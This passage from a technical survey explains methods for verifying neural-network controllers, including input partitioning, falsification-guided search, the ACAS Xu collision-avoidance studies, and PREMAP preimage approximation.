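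Xiang and colleagues' algorithm cuts a box only if its computed output range touches the unsafe set, so boxes with output ranges far from that set stay large. For a random network with two inputs, five hidden layers of ten neurons and two outputs, the algorithm proved safety with 4,095 boxes in 21 seconds, compared with 111,556 boxes and 294 seconds for an earlier method with a uniform grid. For a network that predicts the position of a robot arm from its two joint angles, it needed 15 boxes instead of 729. Both networks were safe on the whole domain. These results therefore make the method look better for mapping than it is, because when the safe region's border runs through the domain, the boxes along it have to be small under any rule.

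Using a tighter bounding method can matter more than cutting up the input region. Everett and colleagues allowed each method 100 bounding passes to find the lower limits of a network's outputs. On a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, interval arithmetic with their best cutting rule had an error of 0.17, while one pass of CROWN, a linear relaxation method, had an error of 0.22 without any cutting. On a much deeper network, the error was 31 for interval arithmetic with cutting and 0.9 for one pass of CROWN without it. Combining CROWN with cutting reduced the error on the deeper network to 0.00005.

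Their cutting rule always refines the box whose computed outputs extend furthest beyond a set of simulated outputs. It performed better on the deeper network, but worse on the small one, than an older rule that takes boxes in the order they were stacked. Every undecided box in a map must be examined eventually, so the order matters mainly when time is short. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* recommends sampling some points to find regions whose samples all agree, and then trying the largest candidate regions first.

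### Cutting along the way

So far, all cuts have been to the starting set. An analysis of a closed loop can also cut later, at the moment when the boxes become too wide. Harapanahalli and colleagues do this at each control step:

- follow a box for a fraction of the step and estimate from its growth how wide it will be at the end;
- if that exceeds a limit set by the user, go back to the start of the step and halve every side;
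- bound the network afresh for the smaller boxes only down to a chosen depth of cutting, and let boxes below that depth reuse the bounds of the box they were cut from, because bounding the network is usually the most expensive part.

On a standard test with two state variables, the method was 33% more accurate than the best existing partitioning methods and took a quarter of the time. The gains were smaller for a vehicle with four state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Cutting along the way, rather than cutting only the starting set, reduced the computing time from 4.3 to 3.3 seconds and the volume of the final set by 2%. A looser width limit reduced the time further, to 2.6 seconds, but produced a final set 23% larger than cutting only at the start.

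CLIPPER makes similar cuts with linear bounds that span several time steps. It divides the set of states at an intermediate step into cells, restarts the analysis from each cell and declares the loop safe if every cell passes. Akinwande and colleagues compared this with cutting only the starting set, allowing each method 96 pieces. CLIPPER's final sets were 1.4 times smaller for a simple wheeled robot and took 25% longer to compute. For a rotating spacecraft, they were 1.7 times smaller and took 15% longer.

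On 12 cases from the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition, converted to discrete time, CLIPPER proved six of the eight in which the requirement holds and computed reachable sets for the four in which it does not. CORA, the next best tool, handled eight of the 12. No tool in the comparison handled the spacecraft docking case or the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, although CORA has proved the quadrotor safe in continuous time. Better partitioning has therefore raised the limit on what can be verified, but that limit still depends on the number of state variables.

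Another way to handle an undecided box is to change the region being certified. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes an algorithm for regions defined by thresholds on a function *V* of the state. The algorithm bounds a batch of boxes and searches the worst unproved one for a counterexample. If it finds one, it adjusts the thresholds to exclude that point, and then halves the unproved boxes. It ends either with a region in which every box has passed or with no region. The drawback is that the region can only have the shapes that *V* allows.

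### The ACAS Xu map

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) maps the starting states of an aircraft controlled by the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. An encounter begins when another aircraft, the intruder, comes within sensor range at 8,000 feet, and ends when it leaves that range. The two aircraft must never come within 500 feet of each other. Once a second, the controller chooses between flying straight and turning left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. It uses five of the 45 networks, and the previous command determines which one it uses for the next choice.

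The starting states form a two-dimensional surface, defined by the intruder's position on the 8,000-foot circle and its heading. Clavière and colleagues divided the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the inward headings into 316 intervals of 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees). They enclosed each of the resulting 198,764 cells in a box.

The analysis follows each box for up to 20 seconds. Because there are only five possible commands, it can store each box with the command in force, which preserves the link between state and command that plain interval methods lose. If the networks might issue several commands from the same box, the analysis follows all of them. To limit the number of boxes, it keeps at most five at a time by merging the closest pair with the same command, which loses some precision.

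When the proof failed for a starting box, they halved it in both position coordinates and in heading, which gave eight smaller boxes, and tried again. They allowed two rounds of this, so one starting box could become as many as 64. The coverage formula weights each certified box by its size:

coverage = 100/198,764 × (*n*₀ + *n*₁/8 + *n*₂/64) per cent,

where *n*₀, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of boxes certified after no, one and two rounds of splitting. For example, if five of a box's eight pieces pass in the first round, and 12 of the 24 pieces made from the other three pass in the second, the box counts as 5/8 + 12/64, or 81% certified.

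The computation took about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores, and the coverage was 90.3%. The other 9.7% is undecided, and Clavière and colleagues left searching it for collisions to future work. Bak and Tran later found collisions in the closed loop of the ACAS Xu networks.

Coverage was lowest, at about 75%, when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right, and ranged from 85% to 100% elsewhere. The low-coverage sectors also took the most computation, about 50,000 seconds for every 500 feet of the circle, compared with 1,000 seconds or less elsewhere. Clavière and colleagues take this as a sign that the most critical encounters come from the side and not from straight ahead. That is plausible, but coverage could also be low because the bounds are looser there, or because the algorithm leaves a box undecided if it cannot show that the encounter ends within 20 seconds.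 Encounters may last longer than that when the aircraft fly nearly parallel courses, since at these speeds they can approach each other as slowly as 100 feet per second.

The 90.3% is also only an approximate share of encounters. The starting positions lie on a curve, but the boxes around them are halved in two position coordinates, so some pieces contain no possible starting position, and the formula gives these the same weight as the rest. Cutting along the arc and the heading would have avoided this and produced four pieces per cut instead of eight. Clavière and colleagues suggest cutting only the most influential variable.

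The most important restriction is that the set-up puts both aircraft at the same altitude, has the intruder fly straight, and fixes the speeds at 700 feet per second for the aircraft with the controller and 600 for the intruder. The map does not cover any other pair of speeds. Dividing each speed range into ten intervals would multiply the number of boxes by 100, and at the same rate the computation would take more than three years instead of 12 days.

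### Checking only the critical cells

Some of that work may be unnecessary, because in most states of an encounter the next command makes no difference to whether a collision is avoidable. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, uses this fact in a simplified game. Two aircraft fly towards each other at constant horizontal speed and choose only their vertical acceleration. One, the intruder, tries to hit the other, which can accelerate more strongly and is controlled by a small network with two layers of 16 neurons.

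They sorted the states by what the aircraft can still do against the worst possible intruder:

- in a *safeable* state, it can still escape at the next step whatever it does now;
- in a *critical* state, it can still escape at the next step, but only if it chooses a suitable acceleration now;
- in an *unsafe* state, no choice now guarantees an escape at the next step;
- in a *fail* state, a collision is unavoidable or already happening.

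An aircraft that starts in a safeable or critical state can lose its escape route only through a wrong choice in a critical state. If the network chooses correctly in every critical state, no collision can happen, however long the encounter lasts. Proving the closed loop safe therefore requires checking only an open-loop property, that the network's choice in each critical state keeps to a permitted range of accelerations. Unlike the rule for braking controller B, this property comes from an analysis of the plant, so meeting it guarantees safety.

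Only 185,000 of the 23.2 million cubes (0.8%) in the space of relative altitude, relative vertical speed and time to horizontal conflict were critical, which greatly reduced the verification work. Genin and colleagues could verify only 21,400 of the critical cubes. Over 90% of the rest contained a counterexample, so most of the uncertified cubes here reflect real mistakes by the controller, not loose bounds. In a random sample of scenarios, only 9.9% ever entered a critical cube, where the controller's choice mattered. Random testing would therefore have made this controller look much safer than it is.

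The method depends on knowing where the critical states are. In this game, Genin and colleagues could compute them from the geometry of two aircraft with bounded accelerations. That may not be possible for a plant with complicated dynamics, and finding its critical states can then be as hard as the original problem.

### Partitioning in backward analysis

Rober and colleagues, who cut both the unsafe set and the boxes of candidate states, count the cost of their backward analysis in linear programs, optimisation problems that a computer solves quickly. Each piece needs one minimum and one maximum per state variable and time step, so the total is

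2 × (state variables) × (pieces of the candidate box) × (pieces of the unsafe set) × (time steps).

The candidate box and the unsafe set can each be cut into pieces, and the number of linear programs depends only on the product of the two piece counts. Rober and colleagues show that the error depends heavily on how that product is split between them. Their test case has two state variables and five time steps. With the candidate box in 144 pieces and the unsafe set whole, the error had reached a floor that cutting the candidate box further could not lower. Enclosing the sets in rotated rectangles instead of upright ones did not remove the floor. With the candidate box in nine pieces and the unsafe set in 16, the method needed the same 2,880 linear programs, but the error came close to zero. Cutting only the unsafe set gave the worst results, because the candidate boxes stayed large and the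 bounds on the network stayed loose.

Those results apply to linear plants. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* extends the cutting of candidate boxes to nonlinear plants and combines backward with forward analysis. It also computes inner approximations, which are sets of states that are certain to end up in a given target. With the unsafe set as the target, an inner approximation would prove a whole region unsafe, whereas simulation can only find individual failures.

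## Using found failures to direct the search

A single failing run shows that a box does not belong in the certified region, and finding one usually takes far less computation than attempting a proof. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* notes that industry relies on *falsification*, the search for such runs, because it works on large systems. Verifiers increasingly use falsification to decide where a proof is worth attempting.

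### Scoring how close a run comes to failure

Falsification tools compute a *robustness score* for each run, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. A score near zero means the run came close to the limit. These scores can guide the search before it has found any failure, which pass-or-fail results could not do.

For the braking car, the score can be the distance left to the obstacle when the car stops, counted as negative if the car would have stopped beyond it. Controller B brakes only in the last 10 metres, so from any start further away its score is 10 − *v*²/16 metres, where *v* is the starting speed in metres per second. A start at 10 metres per second scores 3.75, one at 12 scores 1.0 and one at 13 scores −0.56. Because the score falls as the speed rises, it can direct the search towards fast starts before any crash has been found.

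Requirements with several parts need rules for combining scores. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, give the usual ones:

- if a condition must always hold, take the lowest score during the run;
- if it must hold at some moment, take the highest;
- if two conditions must both hold, take the lower of their scores;
- if either is enough, take the higher.

An optimiser then tries to push the score below zero. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, use simulated annealing, which works as follows:

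1. Pick a random input, simulate the run and compute its score.
2. Change the input slightly and simulate again.
3. If a score is negative, stop and report the failure.
4. If the new score is lower than the old one, continue from the new input. If it is higher by Δ, continue from the new input only with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* falls as the search goes on.
5. After a set number of changes, start again from another random input, until the time runs out.

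Accepting some worse inputs lets the search leave a dip in the score that never reaches zero.

When a requirement has several parts and one is easy to break, the optimiser can keep finding the same kind of failure and miss the others. Shi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must keep its heading within 90 degrees and stay within 2 metres of the centre of the road. To avoid this problem, their tool, Synthify, works on one part at a time and sometimes picks that part at random. During the search, it also replaces the network with a few linear formulas that imitate it and run faster. On eight control systems, Synthify found its first failure 12.8 times faster than PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, and its failures covered more than twice as many parts of the requirements.

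Falsification can also locate the border of the safe set. Controller B passes at 12 metres per second and fails at 13, so halving the interval between them ten times locates the border to within a millimetre per second, at about 12.65. For a real network, this gives only one point on the border, and there may be other failures on the side that looks safe.

Failures can also show which variables a map needs. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, in which a network estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from a camera image. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line within 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in only 55% of about 4,000 simulated runs with random starting positions, weather and times of day, and it left the runway in 9%.

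Plotting the scores against each variable showed that TaxiNet failed in the early morning, near a crossing with another runway, and erratically on clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's shadow, which enters the picture after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. A map with only position and heading on its axes would not have shown this. They then retrained the network on images from more varied conditions, and one version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%.

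Even if every run passes, the search proves nothing about the inputs it did not try. SobolBox, which gave many wrong results in the 2025 VNN-COMP, bases its "safe" verdicts on samples. Ladner and colleagues quote its developer's warning that these verdicts are "high-confidence but unsound".

### Simulating first and proving afterwards

Falsification and proof complement each other in a simple loop:

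1. Simulate runs from many points in a box.
2. If any run fails, do not try to certify the box. Halve it, or mark it unsafe if it has reached the minimum width.
3. If every run passes, try to prove the box safe.
4. If the proof fails, halve the box and treat both halves in the same way, or leave the box undecided if it has reached the minimum width.

The earlier bisection of the toy controller took 21 bounds to map the domain. Suppose the loop first runs the network at 17 points spaced 1/16 apart. The points from 0.3125 to 0.6875 pass and all others fail. Only six of the boxes the search reaches contain no failing point, so the loop computes six bounds instead of 21. It certifies the same 31.25% of the domain and leaves only the box [0.625, 0.6875] undecided.

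Several tools in the 2026 VNN-COMP search for a failure before attempting a proof on single problems. NNV tests a fixed number of samples and attempts a proof only if none of them fails, starting with its coarsest proof method. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline tool, uses the network's gradients to search for a failure, then attempts a proof with two kinds of linear bound.

A counterexample is easy to check, since anyone can run the network on it, but very close to the border the result can depend on rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tolerance in earlier competitions could make two contradictory answers both count as correct, because one tool could prove the requirement while another found an input that broke only a slightly loosened version of it. In 2026, the organisers reran every counterexample in a fixed software environment and allowed no tolerance on the input.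 If the output came within 0.0001 of breaking the requirement, the tool kept its points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Leaving a box with such a borderline counterexample out of a map's certified region would be prudent.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, used the same loop to complete the map of the braking car. They simulated many random starts and image variations in each of the 10,000 cells and recomputed every apparent crash in more precise arithmetic. This confirmed crashes in 3,464 cells, so they needed to attempt proofs only for the other 6,536, all of which they proved safe. Forward analysis with tuned bounds and further splitting was enough to prove 2,759 of these safe. Three needed several steps analyzed as one unit, and the remaining 3,774 needed forward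 analysis combined with backward analysis from the obstacle.

Cai and colleagues had already found crashes in 3,463 cells, so their simulations had missed only one unsafe cell. The border they found by simulation was almost perfect, but nobody could have known this without the proofs. The proofs needed a lot of computing time: the whole map took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, about 1,030 of them on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. Conditions also favoured simulation, with only two state variables and 5,000 runs per cell.

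For a version of the car with colour images, Akinwande and colleagues found crashes in 3,498 cells and proved 4,677 safe in 550 hours. Nearly all of the other 1,825 cells are still unanalysed. Both maps depend on a model that generates the camera images. The colour map also uses a simpler vision network than the original benchmark, whose network uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers. In tests limited to 10 hours, they certified 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with the original one.

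Runs that find no failure can also save work. In *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) run a network on 1,000 inputs and put a box around the outputs. No valid bound on the whole output range can be smaller than this box. If interval arithmetic shows that all outputs from one part of the input domain fit inside the box, dividing that part cannot improve the overall bounds, so the algorithm leaves it whole and halves the other parts until they are small enough.

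For a robot arm with two joint angles between 60 and 120 degrees, the simulation-guided method took 397 intervals and 0.14 seconds. A uniform partition needed 16,384 intervals and 4.4 seconds to give the same output bounds. The simulations only determine where to split the intervals, and interval arithmetic still computes the bounds, so an unlucky sample can slow the computation but cannot make the result wrong. In a closed loop, the guided method makes this saving at every control step.

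Failures can also guide the splitting inside a single proof. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, first examine the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. They rank subproblems by how far the computed bound falls below the safe limit and by how many times the verifier has already split the problem. After many splits the bounds are tight, so a bound below the limit is more likely to reflect a real failure. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the same two quantities.

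On 690 image-classification problems, this kind of ranking was up to 80 times faster than existing methods. The gains were largest where a counterexample existed, because the search could stop once it found one. When building a map, ranking should therefore speed up rejecting unsafe boxes more than certifying safe ones.

A search can also start with proof instead of simulation. Tsujio and colleagues study ordinary control programs, where each pass through the code can take one of several branches. With four branches, ten passes allow about a million sequences. Their tool bounds the robustness score for whole groups of sequences at once, discards every group whose lower bound is above zero, and passes the uncertain ones to a falsifier. This made finding failures up to 98% faster in tests on a water tank and a car engine. Proving first helps here because one bound can eliminate many sequences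 that the falsifier would otherwise have to search, whereas for the braking car, simulation was the step that needed the least computation.

If a method finds *every* failure, its list also identifies the safe region, because all the inputs not listed are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports a method that either verifies a collision-avoidance network or lists all its counterexamples, in 47 to 300 seconds. An ordinary falsifier cannot provide such a list, because it cannot establish that it has found every failure.

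### The ACAS Xu study

Bak and Tran used failures to choose the operating conditions. Clavière and colleagues had mapped the ACAS Xu networks at fixed speeds. Bak and Tran studied the same networks but let the speed of the aircraft with the controller vary from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder's speed from 0 to 1,200. They also included encounters in which the two aircraft start at different altitudes and lose their vertical separation at a known time.

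Their method does not need to bound the networks' outputs. It adds a step to the controller that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. The network then has only a finite number of possible inputs, and running it on each one shows exactly which command it gives. The analysis works backwards from a collision, which here means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left:

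1. Divide the collision states into boxes along the grid lines.
2. For each box and each possible last command, compute exactly which states lead there in one second.
3. Run the networks on every grid point among these states, and keep the parts where they really give that command.
4. Repeat from the parts kept. If none are left, no encounter can end in that box. If one of them lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where encounters begin, the rounded controller can cause a collision.

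When Bak and Tran found such a collision, they replayed it with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft stayed apart, they halved one of the grid spacings and searched again. They prove that this loop eventually ends in either a real collision or a safety proof for the rounded controller.

The first attempt covered the whole operating range, with a spacing of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. This gave 1,267,200 boxes, from 4 position squares, 11 ranges for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's, 240 headings, 5 previous commands and 2 altitude cases. The search usually found collisions within a minute, and collisions also occurred with the original networks.

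Many of these failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran guessed that a faster aircraft would be safe. They restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and refined the grid to 250 feet and 50 feet per second. The proof succeeded after 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. When they refined the grid there, they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

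Their second guess was that slow intruders would be safe at any speed of the aircraft itself. It was wrong, because they found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390.1 feet per second. The four collisions they describe in detail have different causes:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Separation (ft) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 309 | The controller orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away |
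| 114 | 1,100 | 254 | The aircraft is already clear of the intruder's path, and the controller turns it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | 498.5 | The controller keeps ordering a right turn in the final seconds |
| 111 | 390 | under 500 | The command flips from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision |

The third case breaks the 500-foot limit by only 1.5 feet, so "collision" overstates it. In the fourth, the command flips just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives very different numbers.

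The proof for 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second covers the controller with rounded inputs. The original networks might fail in that range, because rounding can change a command. The proof also assumes perfect sensors, constant speeds, an immediate response to every command and an intruder that flies straight. The analysis checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could enter and leave it between two checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the computed sets could extend the analysis to the moments in between.

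An operator could remove the first of these gaps by flying with the rounded controller, though it usually performs slightly worse than the original. Bak and Tran think this could appeal to certification authorities, because the rounded controller behaves like a large lookup table and the method works for a network of any size or type.

To see whether testing would have found the same failures, they also ran 150 million random simulations for each altitude case:

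| | Same altitude | Different altitudes at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in any simulated failure (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Highest own speed in a failure from the backward search (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

In the same-altitude simulations, the slowest intruder in a failure flew at 927.6 feet per second, far faster than the 390.1 feet per second in the backward search. Random testing could therefore show that the system was unsafe, but it gave a badly wrong idea of where it was unsafe.

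### Judging a range chosen after the failures

Bak and Tran chose the range from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second after seeing where the system failed. A proof is equally valid whether the range came from a theory, a guess or a list of failures, because it covers every case in the range under its assumptions. In statistics, choosing this way would be a reason for suspicion, because a researcher who tries many subgroups and reports the one with a good result may have picked out a coincidence, and needs new data to confirm it.

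The suspicion is justified if tests are the only evidence for the range. Suppose an engineer had used the simulations above to set a minimum speed of 500 feet per second. None of the 300 million runs would have contradicted this choice, yet the system can fail at 881.6 and 964.1. More random tests would probably have missed these failures too.

A proved range can still be a poor choice for other reasons. This one covers only 18% of the aircraft's speed range, and its lower limit of 1,000 feet per second (about 1,100 kilometres an hour) is faster than airliners normally cruise. The known failure at 964.1 feet per second is less than 4% below that limit. The aircraft may leave the proved range if it slows during a turn or if the speed measurement is slightly off, so an operator would need to set the working limit somewhat higher.

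The range also leaves out some safe conditions. When Bak and Tran fixed the aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, they proved the rounded controller safe in about a minute. Slow flight can therefore be safe, and the combination of the two speeds seems to matter. A map with both speeds on its axes could show more of the safe region than a single minimum speed.

A restriction is also easier to use as an operating rule when the pilot or autopilot controls the restricted variable. They can keep the aircraft's own speed above a limit, but they can't make an intruder fly slowly. Even if the second guess had been correct, it would have been hard to apply, because the controller could only have been switched on after measuring the intruder's speed.

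Engineers can also respond to failures by changing the system instead of restricting its use. Bak and Tran suggest a longer operating range for cases where the turn comes too late, which would probably mean retraining the networks. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) derives repairs from failed proofs.

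## Safe regions of the network's own inputs

Finding every input for which the network's own output meets a requirement is a narrower problem than mapping the closed loop, because it ignores what the plant does next. Computing the exact set of these inputs is infeasible for most networks, so practical methods compute a region inside it.

### The preimage and its size

Let *f* be the network, *X* a bounded domain of inputs and *O* the set of allowed outputs. The *preimage* of *O* is the set of *x* in *X* for which *f*(*x*) is in *O*. For the toy controller, with *X* = [0, 1] and a required output of at least 0.3, the preimage is the interval [0.3, 0.7]. Many controllers give each possible command *i* a score *y*ᵢ and issue the command with the highest score. The inputs that lead to command 1 are the preimage of the outputs with *y*₁ ≥ *y*ᵢ for every other command *i*. Kwiatkowska and Zhang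 (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call finding the preimage backward analysis because it starts from the outputs.

One can pose three problems about the same network and requirement, each at least as hard as the one before:

- *DNN-Verification* (DNN stands for deep neural network): does any input break the requirement?
- *#DNN-Verification*: how many inputs break it?
- *AllDNN-Verification*: which inputs meet it?

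*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counting version, and the paper by Marzari and colleagues on enumerating safe regions added the last version. A continuous domain contains infinitely many inputs, so one either rounds the inputs to a grid before counting or measures volume instead. The *violation rate* is the number of violations divided by the total number of inputs. Two faulty networks both get the verdict "unsafe", but they can be ranked by their violation rates.

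Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, use volumes. Their *quantitative property* (*I*, *O*, *p*) holds if at least a share *p* of the inputs in *I* comply:

vol({*x* in *I* : *f*(*x*) in *O*}) / vol(*I*) ≥ *p*.

The toy controller has this property on [0, 1] for every *p* up to 0.4.

### Why the exact answer is out of reach

The counting paper by Marzari and colleagues gives an exact algorithm that uses bisection and tests each box with a *complete* verifier, meaning one that always reaches a correct answer given enough time. The verifier searches each box for an input that breaks the requirement and for one that meets it. If only one kind exists, the whole box is unsafe or safe, respectively. If both exist, the algorithm halves the box. Loose bounds never leave a box undecided, and on a finite grid the halving ends at single points, if not sooner. In their example, a network with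 two inputs between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals, breaks its requirement at 8,951 of the 10,201 grid points, or 87.7%.

The boxes left at the end form a complete map, so the same algorithm also solves the enumeration problem. But it is slow, taking between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours, and it also ran out of time on the ACAS Xu networks.

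Better programming is unlikely to solve this in general. Ordinary verification is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, in this case a counterexample. #P is the class of problems of counting those solutions. A problem is *#P-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in #P. An algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists expect that no fast algorithm exists for any #P-hard problem.

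The proof turns logical formulas into networks. One example is the formula "(*a* or *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or *b* or *c*)", where each variable is 0 or 1. A network can compute "not *a*" as 1 − *a*, and "*a* or *b* or *c*" as 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*), which is 0 if all three variables are 0 and 1 otherwise. The output neuron adds the values of the two brackets, so it gives 2 exactly when the formula is true, which happens for six of the eight possible inputs. For every formula of this kind, the inputs that give the target output match the satisfying assignments one-to-one. A fast way to count those inputs would therefore also count satisfying assignments, a problem that Leslie Valiant proved #P-complete in 1979. Listing the inputs is at least as hard, because anyone who has the list can count it.

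Estimating the number of violations is also hard. Suppose a fast deterministic algorithm could always estimate it to within a factor of 100. The algorithm would have to return 0 if there were no violations and a positive number otherwise, so it would solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a violation exists. P would then equal NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. The same argument works for any constant factor, and for counting complying inputs as well as violations.

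These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out an exact map of a particular small network. They also don't rule out randomized algorithms with an additive error of a few percentage points. CountingProVe, from the same counting paper, repeatedly cuts the domain in two and keeps one side at random until, after *s* cuts, the remaining part is small enough for an exact count. Each violating input has a 1/2^*s* chance of being in that part, so multiplying the count by 2^*s* gives the right total on average. To make an overestimate unlikely, the algorithm multiplies the result by 2^(−β) and takes the lowest of *t* runs as a lower bound. The chance that this bound is too high is at most 2^(−β*t*), which is under 1% for β = 0.02 and *t* = 350. Doing the same for the complying inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

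For one ACAS Xu network, Marzari and colleagues bounded the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. Plain sampling would be much faster at such rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 12,000 random inputs give an interval three percentage points wide with 99% confidence, and a small network can process them in well under a second. Neither method shows where the violations are. ε-ProVe, also by Marzari and colleagues, and RF-ProVe, from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), use samples to find safe regions, with a probabilistic guarantee.

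### How PREMAP builds an inner approximation

PREMAP keeps the proof and gives up the claim to have found everything. It describes the certified region as a union of *polytopes*, bounded shapes with flat faces, which do not overlap. Each polytope is given by a list of linear inequalities. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For the current region, write each condition on the output as *g*(*x*) ≥ 0 and compute a linear lower bound for *g*. The inputs at which all these lower bounds are at least 0 form a polytope, and every one of them meets the requirement.
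2. Use random points to estimate how much of the preimage each region's polytope misses, and pick the region that misses the most.
3. Split this region in two, either by halving the range of one input or by the sign of one neuron's *z*.
4. Compute a polytope for each part, put both in place of the old one, and go back to the second step. Stop when the union covers a target share of the preimage or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

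On the toy controller, the first round yields no safe region. Over [0, 1], the second neuron's upper line is *x*, so the lower bound is *N*(*x*) ≥ *x* − *x* = 0, which is below 0.3. After a split at 0.5, both neurons are linear in each half. On the left, *N*(*x*) = *x*, which gives [0.3, 0.5], and on the right, *N*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, which gives [0.5, 0.7]. The union of these two pieces is the exact preimage, found after one split. Bisection into boxes would never finish, because repeatedly halving [0, 1] never produces an edge at 0.3 or 0.7. A polytope can follow the border through the middle of a box that bisection would have to leave undecided.

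PREMAP's bounds are the linear relaxations that verifiers use, but it adjusts their slopes α to enlarge the polytope. A verifier adjusts the slopes to raise the bound's lowest value, because verification fails if the bound is too low at even one point. PREMAP estimates the polytope's volume by counting how many random points fall inside it. This count changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for adjusting α. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace it with a smooth score that also rises as a point outside gets closer to the polytope.

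A similar score decides which input to halve. The program tries halving each input and keeps the cut with the best score. The first version of the method, in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023), compared the volumes themselves. Early polytopes are often empty, as in the toy example, and then comparing volumes gives no reason to prefer one cut over another. On three control tasks, the smooth score reduced computing time by about half on average. When PREMAP splits on neurons instead, it picks the neuron whose sign divides the random points most evenly.

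As with bisection, a user can stop the program at any time and keep a valid region. Zhang and colleagues prove that a split never makes the union smaller if fixed rules determine the slopes. This guarantee is lost when the slopes are tuned on random samples, though the polytopes remain valid.

The same steps with upper bounds instead of lower ones give an over-approximation of the preimage, which cannot prove that a share *p* of the inputs comply. For the toy controller, the upper bound *N*(*x*) ≤ *x* gives [0.3, 1], which is 70% of the inputs, although the true share is 40%. An over-approximation is useful when it covers the preimage of the *forbidden* outputs, because every input outside it is safe, as in backward analysis from an unsafe set.

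With neuron splitting, the method is complete for ReLU networks, so it can also prove that a quantitative property is false. Branching on every unstable neuron eventually makes the bounds exact, and if the union still falls short of *p* at that point, the property does not hold. With input splitting, the method is correct when it reports that a property holds, but it may never finish proving that one is false.

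Both statements assume exact volumes, but the algorithm estimates volumes from samples. Every input in the region is still certain to comply, but the region's share of the domain has a sampling error. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) added confidence intervals to a successor called PREMAP2. With 2,000 samples, the intervals were less than one percentage point wide in most of their tasks.

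### What PREMAP can handle

Zhang and colleagues report coverage as the share of the preimage that their polytopes contain, whereas coverage in the earlier maps is a share of the whole domain. A controller that almost never meets its requirement can therefore still have 95% coverage by their measure, if the method finds nearly all of the few inputs that comply.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Polytopes | Share of preimage | Time |
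|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of four parking lots | 2 | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| Vertical aircraft collision avoidance | 4, one fixed | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 2 × 64 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 2 × 64 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Rejoining a lead aircraft | 8 | 2 × 256 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Recognising a digit, noise up to 0.09 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |

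The first two rows are averages over several requirements or networks. The program stopped once it reached its target, 90% in the first two rows and 75% in the others, so it might have been able to cover more than the percentages listed. An exact method took 53 minutes for the parking network and 106 minutes for the collision-avoidance networks, which have only about 20 neurons each. It could not handle the larger controllers.

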